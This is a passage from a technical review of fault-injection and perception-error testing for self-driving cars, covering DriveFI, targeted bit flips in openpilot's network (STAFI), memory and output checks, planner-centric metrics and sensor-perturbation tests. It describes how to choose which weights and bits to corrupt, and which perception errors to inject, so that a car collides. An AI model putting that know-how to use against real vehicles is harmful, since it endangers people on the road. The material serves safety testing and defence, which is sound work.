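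- Many moments on the road are not dangerous. A burst of throttle on an empty highway does no harm.

The car can also recover after a wrong command reaches the wheels. In one run, DriveFI corrupted the throttle for 30 frames in a row, and DriveAV later braked to lose the extra speed. In another run with a 30-frame throttle fault, the car had too little time to stop.

Masking is less reliable when a fault is permanent. In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022) injected random faults while an end-to-end agent drove through three risky situations in CARLA, such as a car cutting in. Of 1,500 transient GPU faults, six (0.4%) caused an accident or moved the car at least 2 metres from its normal path, compared with 31 of 1,539 permanent GPU faults (2%). Random injection can therefore find dangerous faults, but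 it is inefficient for transient ones, needing about 250 runs to find each.

### Safety potential

To find dangerous moments, DriveFI needs a measure of how much room for error the car has. It uses three distances:

- The stopping distance, d_stop, is how far the car would travel before coming to a halt at its maximum comfortable braking.
- The safety envelope, d_safe, is how far it can travel without hitting anything.
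- The safety potential is the difference, δ = d_safe − d_stop.

The car counts as safe while δ is above zero both lengthways and sideways. Lane boundaries count as objects, so leaving the lane also counts as unsafe.

In the group's example, all vehicles are travelling at 33.5 metres per second on a highway. A human driver starts to change lanes in front of the ego vehicle, cutting its safety potential from 20 metres to 2. At that moment, DriveFI raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The ego vehicle speeds up, its safety potential falls below zero, and even braking at the comfortable limit can't prevent a crash.

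A short calculation shows why the timing matters. On a straight road, the stopping distance is v² / 2a, where v is the speed and a is the braking rate. Assuming a is 5 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle needs 33.5² / 10, or about 112 metres, to stop. Going 0.3 metres per second faster adds 2 metres, which is the whole margin. With the original 20-metre margin, the fault would have had to add about 2.9 metres per second to use it up.

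The safety potential is a cautious measure because DriveFI takes the distance to the closest object as the safety envelope, which treats a moving car ahead as if it were standing still. A negative value therefore doesn't mean that a crash is certain, and the group had to check its predictions in the simulator.

### Predicting the effect of a fault

For this search, Jha and colleagues used 41 types of fault, each of which sets one software variable to a wrong value for one frame. Examples are full throttle, a doubled speed reading and an obstacle that disappears. A scenario has 2,400 frames, so there are 98,400 possible faults. Each simulation takes nine minutes, so testing them all would take 615 days.

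DriveFI instead predicts each fault's effect with a Bayesian network, a model of how variables influence one another. The links follow the flow of data through the driving software. For example, the planner's throttle request influences the throttle command, which influences the car's speed a moment later. The network covers three successive moments. It models each variable as a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it, plus random noise, and learns the weights from simulated drives with and without random faults.

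The search has five steps:

1. DriveFI runs the scenario without a fault and records every variable at every moment.
2. It picks a fault f and applies the intervention do(f), which sets the affected variable to the faulty value and cuts its links to its usual causes. Variables that the fault can't influence keep their recorded values.
3. The network estimates the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle at the next moment. From these, DriveFI calculates the new stopping distance and safety potential.
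4. It selects the fault if the safety potential was above zero before and is zero or less afterwards.
5. It runs the selected faults in the full simulator.

Step 2 cuts the links because ordinary statistical associations would mislead the search. In normal driving, a high throttle usually means that the road ahead is clear, so a model that only observed a high throttle would predict no danger. With do(f), the model treats the high throttle as a result of the fault and still accounts for the pedestrian ahead.

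### What DriveFI found and what it may have missed

The group ran the search on three urban scenarios with Apollo. It selected 561 faults in under four hours. Simulating them took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them caused hazards. Those faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 frames.

The paper reports a 3,690-fold speed-up by comparing a four-hour search with 615 days of testing every fault. However, the 615 days cover only one scenario, and the four hours exclude the simulations. Testing every fault in all three scenarios would take about five years, compared with 58 hours for the search and simulations together. That is still roughly 760 times faster, although the 58 hours exclude the random injections needed to train the network.

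The dangerous frames came at moments that make sense, when a pedestrian first entered Apollo's record of its surroundings, when the car began to brake, and in turns with no vehicle ahead to follow. The search made the pedestrian disappear, made the car accelerate, or removed the lane markings. It found no dangerous faults in the scenario where all other traffic was in another lane. It also never selected faults in the camera's own classification of an object, presumably because Apollo combines that classification with lidar data before using it.

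The comparison with random injection is less one-sided than it looks. The 460 hazards came from 295,200 possible faults, or about one in 640, so 5,000 random picks from the same list should have included around eight. The actual random experiments found none, but nearly half of them injected brief GPU faults into DriveAV, a different system.

DriveFI's precision was 82%, but that doesn't show how many dangerous faults the search rejected. The network predicts only one step ahead, so it could miss a fault whose effects build up over several seconds. Its weighted sums may also poorly model software that switches abruptly between driving and stopping.

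Jha and colleagues could have estimated how many dangerous faults the search missed by simulating a random sample of the faults it rejected. A sample of 1,000 would take about six days. As with unflagged frames, even if none of the 1,000 proved hazardous, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That would be nearly 900 dangerous faults, more than the search found. A developer can use DriveFI to collect dangerous faults, but not to conclude that the remaining ones are safe.

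### Flipping bits in openpilot's network

DriveFI assumes that error-correcting code protects the computer's memory. Other groups have tested faults that get past that protection and change the network's weights, which recalculating can't undo.

openpilot's driving network, Supercombo, had about 5.8 million weights in the version that Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, tested. Each weight has 32 bits, which gives 496 ways to flip two bits in one weight and about 2.9 billion possible faults in total. (The paper gives 5.8 billion because it counts each pair of bits twice.)

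The group ranked the weights by an importance score, I = (g × w)², where w is the weight and g is the gradient, the rate at which the error in the planned path changes with that weight. The product g × w estimates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.0004.

They then flipped two bits in one weight per run. Flipping bits in randomly chosen weights led to hazards in 2.6% of runs, compared with 22.7% for the 50 highest-ranked weights. Accidents occurred in at most 0.5% of runs in both cases. openpilot often detected a problem and handed control back to the driver, which the group treated as preventing the accident, although a real driver would still have had to react in time.

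A high score doesn't show which bit to flip, and the choice makes an enormous difference. Computers store such a weight as a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. For a weight of 0.5:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the mantissa | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues present STAFI, which chooses the bits as well as the weights. It takes the 100 highest-ranked weights, flips one bit at a time and measures how the planned path changes on recorded drives. It keeps the flip that stretches the path furthest forward if the goal is acceleration, or shifts it furthest sideways if the goal is a swerve, then repeats the search for a second flip. The lower half of each weight's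 bits rarely matters, so STAFI skips it and tests only about 1,600 bits in each round.

STAFI then times its faults for dangerous moments. It triggers acceleration using the same STPA-based rule as the 2018 openpilot experiments, and steers the car left or right when it is already close to that side of its lane.

### Separating the choice of bits from the timing

Zhao and colleagues ran openpilot 0.8.9 in CARLA, in four situations, including a curve and a vehicle cutting in. They ran the full method 400 times, repeating each of five types of fault 20 times in each situation. The baselines flipped the signs of two weights, chosen at random from the whole network or from the 50 or 20 highest-ranked weights. "Random" timing meant a random moment between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was already going fast and close to the vehicle ahead.

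| Timing | Choice of bits | Too close to vehicle ahead | Out of lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random weights | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Top 50 weights | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Top 20 weights | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | STAFI | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Context | Random weights | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
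| Context | Top 50 weights | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Context | Top 20 weights | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Context | STAFI | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits accounts for most of the effect. With random timing, choosing the bits raised the share of runs in which the car got too close to the vehicle ahead from 0.5% to 31%. Timing the fault by context as well raised that share to 42.25%. Context-based timing added only 3 percentage points for forward collisions and 2 for side collisions, which could easily be chance. It also made hazards appear sooner, after an average of 3.6 seconds instead of 6.5.

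The baselines were unusually weak, though, because they flipped only signs. That leaves a weight's size unchanged, while STAFI could also flip exponent bits and make a weight vastly larger. Schmedding and colleagues allowed other bits to flip too, and faults in their top 50 weights led to hazards in 22.7% of runs. In the new experiment, faults in the top 50 did no worse than no fault. The driving situations differed, but the restriction to signs probably explains much of the gap. A better baseline would flip random exponent bits in the highest-ranked weights.

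The paper's main claim is that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best baseline. That figure matches the sum of STAFI's two hazard rates (42.25 + 76) divided by the same sum for the top 20 weights with random timing (3 + 1), so it compares how often hazards occurred, not how many different dangerous faults each method found. The search appears to return the same bits for a given type of fault, so the 400 runs may have tested only a few bit pairs.

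Still, the experiment shows that two well-chosen bits can make openpilot crash the car. The group also found the weakness in the newer version 0.10.3, which has a different network design and stores each weight in 16 bits. In two situations, with faults chosen to cause acceleration, the car got too close in 35% of runs and had a forward collision in 27.5%.

### How likely such a fault is

Random injections are a better guide to accidental faults than a search for the worst pair of bits, because a particle strikes memory at random. In Schmedding and colleagues' experiment, only about one in 40 random injections led to a hazard. Most memory faults would miss the network, because Supercombo's weights take up about 23 megabytes, or less than 0.1% of the memory in a computer with 32 gigabytes.

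Neither group estimates how often double-bit faults happen in cars. Both cite a field study of server memory to justify their choice of fault. In *Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (2024), Beigi, Cao and colleagues report that they had decoded some error addresses wrongly in that study, which included a breakdown of fault patterns. Double-bit faults certainly occur, but estimating their exact rate in driving computers would require better data.

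Very rare faults can still matter across a large fleet. For the highest safety level, ISO 26262 requires the main chip of a self-driving car to have fewer than 10 remaining failures per billion hours. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, that limit would allow up to three failures a year across the fleet. The rarity of accidental faults offers no protection against an attacker who can flip chosen bits, a case that Zhao and colleagues include in their threat model.

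The assumption that faults flip only one or two bits is also doubtful for the GPU's processing circuits. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in a detailed model of a data-centre GPU and examined 600 million corrupted values. About half had become zero. Among the other ordinary wrong values, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit, and exponent bits were the least affected. DriveFI's small flips may therefore be a poor model of a damaged GPU. The result is less relevant to STAFI, which models faults in memory, where exponent bits are stored in the same way as other bits.

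### Memory protection and output checks

The usual code for protecting memory adds 8 check bits to every 64-bit block of data. It corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two, but three or more can go unnoticed. If both of STAFI's flips fell in the same block, the computer would detect the error and could reload the network, and if they fell in different blocks, it would correct both. The search doesn't seem to require the two bits to be in the same weight, so many of its faults might have no effect on a computer with this protection. A developer without it could regularly calculate a checksum, a short number computed from the stored weights, and compare it with the checksum of the correct weights.

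Checking for impossible numbers helps much less. In Tung and colleagues' simulations, only about 1% of corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", the code for an invalid result. Ranger, the method in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020), limits the values inside a network to the range they had in normal operation. Schmedding and colleagues tried it on Learning by Cheating, an end-to-end research agent. For two faults in the early and middle layers, accidents fell from 100% of runs to zero. For two faults near the output, accidents still happened in 100% and 78% of runs, because a value at the edge of the normal range can still be badly wrong. Ranger would probably also miss many values that turned into zero, since zero is often within the normal range.

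Another approach is to compare two copies of the driving agent. DiverseAV, built by Jha, Cui and colleagues, runs both copies on the same processor and gives them alternate camera frames. Consecutive frames show nearly the same road but differ in many bits, so a hardware fault tends to affect the copies differently. DiverseAV raises an alarm if the copies' commands differ by more than they ever did in fault-free training drives.

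At its best setting, DiverseAV caught 87% of the dangerous GPU faults, and 87% of its alarms were for dangerous faults. Two copies that received every frame on separate processors caught 84%, but only 18% of their alarms were for dangerous faults, because they also reacted to many harmless ones. DiverseAV needs twice the memory but almost no extra processing, since each copy handles half the frames. The results come from only about 30 dangerous runs, so the true detection rate could be noticeably lower.

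Protecting every module equally can be wasteful. Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, injected brief bit flips into Autoware and counted how many changed its final output. Errors in sensing and perception rarely did, but 80% of errors in the last control step did. The group therefore used cheap outlier checks for perception and duplicate hardware for planning and control, which need little computing:

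| Protection | Computing delay | Extra energy for computing | Errors that reached the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | None | 46.5% |
| Outlier checks everywhere | 245 ms | 33% | 24.2% |
| Running everything twice | 347 ms | 75% | 11.7% |
| Three copies of the hardware | 164 ms | 170% | 0% |
| Saving and restoring the computer's state | 610 ms | 92% | 0% |
| Mixed protection | 173 ms | 4% | 0% |

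The delay matters because the car keeps moving while it computes. At the group's test speed of 5.6 metres per second, saving and restoring the state adds about 2.5 metres to the distance the car travels before it can react, while the mixed method adds 5 centimetres. The mixed method's 0% doesn't mean that no error could get through, since the group tested only a sample of faults.

This approach suits modular systems better than end-to-end ones. In openpilot, one network plans the path, so perception and planning share the same weights. If a fault corrupts those weights, duplicate controller hardware will still steer the car along the wrong path.

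## When a perception error becomes a driving failure

If a detector misses a parked car far down a side street, the ego vehicle drives the same way it would have if the detector had found the car. A miss matters only if the planner would have acted on the object. It usually also has to last long enough to change how the ego vehicle moves, because trackers and controllers smooth out many brief errors. Ordinary detection scores largely ignore both conditions.

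Half of the nuScenes detection score (NDS) is AP averaged over all object classes. The other half rewards accurate positions, sizes, headings, speeds and other attributes for the objects the detector found. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) took the correct boxes for nuScenes scenes and deleted five vehicles from each. NDS stayed roughly the same whether the deleted vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

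### Measuring the change in the plan

Philion and colleagues proposed running the same planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measuring how much the plan changes. They call their measure planning KL-divergence (PKL). For a detector A, it is

PKL(A) = Σ D( p(x | o*) ‖ p(x | A(s)) )

where s is the recent sensor data, o* is the list of true objects and x is the ego vehicle's position at a future moment. The planner gives a probability p for each possible position, and the sum runs over moments in the next four seconds. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution, Q, departs from another, P:

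D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero when the two are identical, so a perfect detector has a PKL of zero.

Suppose the self-driving car can be in only two positions at some future moment, behind a stopped van or farther down the road. Given the true objects, the planner assigns these positions probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the detector misses the van, the probabilities swap, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses a car in a side street and the probabilities shift only to 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.002. AP would count one missed vehicle in each case.

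The planner in PKL is a neural network that receives a map and the boxes from the last two seconds. Philion and colleagues trained it on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths in nuScenes. When they deleted vehicles from the scenes, PKL rose more for near and fast ones. They also used PKL to rank the mistakes of a leading detector of the time. The worst was a false detection directly in front of the ego vehicle, which made the truck ahead appear to be moving backward, so the planner predicted that the car would stop. In the scene with the best score, the detector reported several nonexistent pedestrians, but the car was waiting at a traffic light.

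The group then showed online workers pairs of error sets that PKL and NDS ranked differently, and asked which set was more dangerous. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 answers. Some comments suggest that workers misunderstood the task, and the experiment did not test which errors would have caused a crash.

PKL has other weaknesses. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) points out that it relies on one particular planner, so a worse score could result from a flaw in either the detector or the planner. Retraining the planner on different data could also change the scores, and a given PKL value is hard to interpret, according to *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021). The formula also assumes that the planner receives no new information for four seconds, whereas a real car replans many times a second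 and may abandon a bad plan almost at once.

### Ordinary scores can still rank detectors

In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) calculated PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge and found that it correlated only somewhat with mean AP. The two metrics therefore measure different things, but the correlation doesn't show which one better predicts how a car will drive.

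A direct test favoured the ordinary scores. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving agent and ran each on 36 busy routes in CARLA. They then compared several measures with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Instead of PKL, they used a simpler planner-aware measure, the distance between the paths planned with true and with detected objects. The table gives the strength of each correlation, ignoring its sign:

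| Measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| AP | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Giving nearby objects more weight in AP raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, though it lowered the correlation with the driving score.

With only 16 detectors, these differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the AP correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, which includes every other value in that column. The 16 detectors also came from eight designs, each tested halfway through training and at the end, so some may have been much worse than others and easy to rank. The group calculated the scores from the same drives in which the collisions happened, so a developer who measures AP on a separate dataset would probably find a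 weaker relationship.

Still, AP looks like a reasonable way to choose between two detectors, and the offline measures took about four minutes to calculate, compared with three days for a full driving test. AP is much less useful for deciding whether a particular kind of miss is dangerous.

### Corrupting the object list

To find out whether an error leads to a crash, a tester has to let the planner drive with it. The tester can do this with a perception error model, which corrupts the simulator's correct list of objects before the planner receives it, for example by moving a cyclist half a metre to the left.

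Like other faults injected into a module's output, these errors take little compute to test, but testing them doesn't show what would cause them. They also require a planner that takes a list of objects as input. Unrealistic simulator graphics don't matter, because no detector processes the images. But the results are reliable only to the extent that the invented errors match those of a real detector.

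Realistic errors can be learned from a real detector's mistakes. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) ran BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar, on nuScenes and trained a small network on its mistakes. For each true object, the network predicts whether BEVFusion would find it and how far off the position would be. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) shows the benefit of a similar stand-in for a lidar detector. The stand-in reproduced collisions that followed from a missed vehicle and a missed pedestrian, which would not have happened if the planner had received the true objects.

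A model that starts from the true objects may be unable to add one that isn't there, as Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) note in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. A model can also get the timing of errors wrong. Suppose a detector misses a van in 10% of frames, at 10 frames a second. If the model treats every frame as independent, it gives a full second of misses a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But low sun that hides the van in one frame will probably hide it in the next too, so real one-second gaps are far more common. They are also harder for a tracker to bridge than scattered misses. Some groups have therefore built models that learn how a detector's errors persist over time.

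### Six kinds of error at one intersection

Nascimento and colleagues specified the perception errors by hand. They call these errors hallucinations, meaning any false perception that the control software treats as real, including a failure to notice a vehicle. In their simulation, a self-driving car has to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with the right of way approach from the left at up to 54 km/h. The car's control software looks for a gap in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in the middle of it.

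The group ran 18,356 crossings, 8,695 with error injection switched off and 9,661 with it switched on. All of them included ordinary sensor noise. The table compares each type of error with the runs without injection:

| Type | What the control software receives | Odds of a collision (95% confidence interval) | Change in smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One vehicle is absent | 5.20 times (3.91–6.88) | −1.42 m |
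| Blind region | Vehicles in a sector 40–60° wide are absent | 4.92 times (3.69–6.54) | −1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Positions are off by an angle of 5–25° | 2.52 times (1.94–3.27) | −1.72 m |
| Phantom | One vehicle does not exist | 2.23 times (1.53–3.17) | −1.60 m |
| Latency | Positions are 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 times (1.11–2.81) | −1.11 m |
| Linear drift | All distances are wrong by the same percentage | 1.46 times (0.68–2.74) | −1.52 m |

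The smallest distance is the closest the ego vehicle came to another vehicle. Without injection, it averaged 8.62 metres, and the published regression implies that about 1.3% of crossings ended in a collision. Five times those odds means a collision in roughly 6% of crossings.

Linear drift was the only type without a statistically significant rise in collisions, even though the distances shrank. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that it creates a hidden risk that could cause collisions under other conditions. A simpler explanation is that they tested it less. Linear drift had one setting, so it had about 480 runs, while angular drift had eight settings and almost 3,900 runs. The regression figures imply about nine collisions with linear drift, compared with six at the normal rate. The confidence interval ranges from lower odds of collision than normal to almost three times the normal odds.

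The shorter distances are also doubtful evidence of hidden risk. In half of the injection runs, the software decided once, at the start, whether the error would occur, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so on average only about 18% of these runs contained an error. Yet the smallest distance in these runs was 1.73 metres shorter on average. To explain this alone, the errors would have had to shorten the distance by an average of about 9.5 metres in the runs where they occurred, which is more than the 8.62 metres available. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must account for most of the change.

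The collision results are more believable because the odds of a collision rise with the probability of the error. At error probabilities of 1% and 5%, the odds did not differ significantly from normal, but at 50% they were 8.53 times as high. Many of the runs contained no error, so the figures in the table probably understate the danger of an error that does occur.

The ranking may not apply elsewhere, because much of it depends on this one intersection. Angular drift of 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while drift to the left had no significant effect at any angle. All the traffic came from the left, so a two-way street could give a different result. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle in the line raised the odds about sixfold, but doing the same with the third vehicle lowered them to about a quarter. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one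 of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. The delay needed to raise the odds would presumably change with the speed of the traffic.

The control software was also deliberately simple. Nascimento and colleagues say the sizes of the effects apply only to this scenario and set-up, but they expect the method to carry over to others.

### Crashes with almost perfect perception

Sadeghi and colleagues asked how good perception can be while the car still crashes. They call the errors that lead to these crashes adversarial perception errors. They score each sequence of perceived objects, with 1 being perfect, and look for the highest score α such that some sequence scores above α and still makes the planner break a driving rule, in this case by colliding.

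Trying every possible sequence would be hopeless, so the search starts with a large error and shrinks it:

1. It removes one vehicle from the object list for the whole run, and repeats this for each vehicle. It keeps the vehicles whose removal causes a collision.
2. For each of these, it repeatedly halves the range of possible start and end times to find a shorter gap that still causes the collision.
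3. It restores some of the missing detections at random, with small errors in position and heading. It keeps a change if the score rises and the car still crashes.

The group tested two planners in CARLA. One computes an optimal path, and the other follows a fixed path and adjusts its speed with a standard car-following formula. A tracker kept tracking each vehicle for up to a second after its last detection. Before the search, the group drew 100 random sets of errors from their BEVFusion error model for each scenario and tuned the system until none of these sets caused a collision.

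The search nevertheless found collisions in all five scenarios. This table shows the version that also penalized long gaps in detection:

| Scenario | Missed detections after step 2 | Missed detections after step 3 | Average position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 172 of 465 | 63 of 473 | 0.55 m | 0.78 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 69 of 682 | 35 of 709 | 0.05 m | 0.96 |
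| Overtaking with oncoming traffic | 63 of 341 | 2 of 341 | 0.21 m | 0.94 |
| Right turn | 70 of 817 | 6 of 813 | 0.14 m | 0.96 |
| Left turn | 48 of 378 | 1 of 384 | 0.12 m | 0.95 |

When the search maximized NDS alone, it found a left turn that ended in a crash even though there was only one missed detection, the average position error was 6 centimetres and the NDS was 0.98. The errors were concentrated at moments when the two vehicles were close, which the averages don't show. In some runs, a vehicle's position shifted a little further each time it was reported, which misled the tracker.

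Most of these sequences scored higher than 99% of the scenes that BEVFusion processed in a nuScenes sample. The comparison somewhat favors these sequences, because the search generally left vehicles uninvolved in the crash perfectly detected, whereas a real detector also loses points on distant cars that don't matter. But this also illustrates the group's main point that a score averaged over all objects can't rule out a fatal error on one of them.

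Sadeghi and colleagues randomly altered the dangerous patterns by switching detections on or off and shifting positions. The share of runs that still crashed fell quickly, while the perception scores fell more slowly. Most patterns near the dangerous ones in the planner's input space are therefore harmless, even though they score about as well.

This makes an accidental crash of this kind less likely, but the group could not estimate by how much. Under their error model, the individual patterns were fairly typical of BEVFusion. The overall risk also depends on how many such patterns there are and how much of the input space they occupy, which nobody can calculate directly. The 100 random samples produced no collisions, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%.

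The patterns are more useful for finding a planner's weak points. If a planner turns across oncoming traffic because a car's reported heading is off by two degrees, a developer can give the planner a larger safety margin.

### The same image change in two kinds of test

Developers often test a perception network on its own by altering its input images and checking how much its output gets worse. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) investigated whether these alterations also disturb driving. They collected 38 types of image perturbation from earlier work and tested 32, leaving out most of those that distorted the road so much that even a person couldn't choose the right steering.

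For the component test, they used SegFormer, a network that assigns each pixel to a class such as road or vehicle, on computer-generated street scenes. For the system test, they used DAVE-2, a small end-to-end network that steers and controls speed, on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Each figure below averages five intensities:

| Perturbation | SegFormer's IoU | DAVE-2 success, Udacity | DAVE-2 success, Donkey Car |
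|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Sharpening | 0.66 | 60% | 94% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |

The two kinds of test can give different results for the same perturbation. Impulse noise was among the worst perturbations for SegFormer but hardly affected DAVE-2. Snow barely affected SegFormer but made DAVE-2 fail most of its runs in the Udacity simulator.

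However, SegFormer is not part of DAVE-2, so the comparison shows only that a perturbation can harm one network and not another. This is a weaker finding than showing that a component test fails to predict how the system containing that component drives. The two simulators' results also differ from each other about as much as either differs from the component test's results. The group attributes this to differences in how the simulators model the car's movement.

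### From a recording to a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the same driving systems at every level. It applied 41 camera and 31 lidar perturbations to two systems. The camera system was a steering network similar to DAVE-2. The lidar system was Autoware Mini, a modular driving agent that finds obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a neural network.

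The group first altered a two-minute recording and measured how much each system's output changed. Next, they replayed recorded data on the car's own computers to check whether each perturbation ran fast enough. Finally, they altered the live sensor data while a full-size Volkswagen Passat drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars partly in its lane.

Some of the most detailed weather simulations were too slow to pass the speed check. One snow model took about 36 seconds per lidar scan, and the limit was a fifth of a second. The group wrote simpler simulations of rain, snow and fog for the car.

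Several perturbations did far more or far less harm on the road than expected from the recording. In this table, the offline effect for the camera is the mean squared change in steering, which ranged from 0.01 to 2.66. For lidar, it is the share of normal detections that remained.

| Perturbation | Offline effect | Result on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, high-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route at the highest intensity |
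| Camera, pixelation | 0.10 | Steered too far after 72% of the route at the highest intensity |
| Camera, raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest intensity |
| Camera, highlighted edges | 0.65 | Completed the route at the highest intensity |
| Lidar, impulse noise | 96% remained | Failed at all three intensities |
| Lidar, uniform noise on detected objects | 97% remained | Collided at all three intensities |
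| Lidar, fewer beams | 75% remained | Collided at two of three intensities |
| Lidar, random thinning of points | 74% remained | Completed the route at the highest intensity |

The last two rows are especially telling, since the offline measure rates them as almost equally bad.

Averages explain part of the mismatch because they can hide brief errors. Changing the camera's white balance had an average effect of only 0.01, but at one point it changed the steering by about a sixth of a turn of the wheel. With lidar, the car detected at least 94% of nearby vehicles on average in the runs it completed, but during the drives it lost some vehicles for a few frames before detecting them again. The group suspects that these brief misses were enough to cause collisions. The car therefore cannot always recover from a brief error, particularly when it has to squeeze past an obstacle a few metres away.

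Across all perturbations and intensities, the offline results still partly predicted failures on the car. The rank correlation between offline effect and failure on the car was 0.56 for the camera and 0.40 for lidar, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that none of the five worst camera settings offline were among the five worst on the car. This comparison means little, because they seem to have driven each setting only once. A single run either fails or succeeds, so more than 30 camera settings tied for worst.

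Each test was also run only once, so chance explains some of the disagreements in the table. A car that collides after 96% of the route might have completed it on a second attempt. All the tests used the same street, vehicle and two driving systems, and the steering network had learned to drive on that street.

The group also trained the steering network further on altered images and compared it with the original in real conditions. Each version made three runs in each condition. In normal weather, both completed every run. On a wet road, in low sun, with mud on the windscreen, and with raindrops on the windscreen, the retrained version completed all 12 runs and the original completed only one. The perturbations were therefore useful for training, even though many look nothing like real weather.

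The simulated raindrops were less reliable as a test. The original network completed its route with simulated raindrops at the highest intensity, but failed all three runs with real ones. The runs with real raindrops covered a longer route on a different day, so the comparison isn't exact. But a developer who had tested only with simulated raindrops, even in a real car on a real street, would have missed the problem.

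## End-to-end and vision-language driving models with degraded sensors

A tester who suspects that Apollo has missed a van can check its list of obstacles. The vision-language-action model AutoVLA produces no such list, so if it misses the van, the only evidence is a planned path that runs into the van. Some end-to-end models also output bounding boxes or lane lines, but the planned path may not depend on them. For example, openpilot displays lane lines but no longer steers by them.

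This makes it hard to tell perception errors from bad decisions. A path that passes too close to a cyclist could mean that the network didn't detect the cyclist, or that it did and misjudged the gap. Many methods for searching recorded drives also don't apply, because a tracker can't track a bounding box across frames if the model never outputs one.

Average scores on recorded drives do little to reveal perception failures. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tests its planner, BridgeAD, on nuScenes with blank camera images. The average path error rose from 0.59 to 2.76 metres, but the collision rate of the planned paths rose only from 0.09% to 1.83%, probably because most recorded scenes contain nothing to hit if the car carries on as before.

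### Covering the obstacle

A more informative test needs scenes where something is in the car's path, and must change only whether the camera can see it. Guo and Song built such a test, called HIDE. Most earlier tests altered the whole image, although low sun, headlights and mud usually spoil only part of it. Those tests can't separate the effect of a poor image from the effect of losing sight of a particular road user.

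Guo and Song kept 691 of 5,043 nuScenes frames. In each, a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist was within 35 metres and close to the path that the human driver then took. They call this road user the hazard, but we use "obstacle" to avoid confusion with an unsafe state. They added glare or a dark smear of dirt to the front camera's image, either over the obstacle or at the same height near the edge of the frame, where it left the obstacle visible. They also simulated fog, rain and the overexposed view at a tunnel exit on all three front-facing cameras.

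The model then planned a path for each version of the scene. Guo and Song counted a collision if a car on that path would hit any road user ahead within five seconds, going by the recorded positions. The results for AutoVLA cover 688 scenes:

| Damage to the images | Collision rate | Scenes that collide only with the damage | Scenes that collide only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | n/a | n/a |
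| Dirt over the obstacle | 20.9% | 39 | 6 |
| Dirt elsewhere | 16.9% | 19 | 14 |
| Moderate glare over the obstacle | 19.9% | 34 | 8 |
| Moderate glare elsewhere | 15.7% | 20 | 23 |
| Strong glare over the obstacle | 20.9% | 44 | 11 |
| Strong glare over the obstacle, latest frame only | 16.6% | 28 | 25 |
| Tunnel exit, latest frame only | 16.6% | 27 | 24 |
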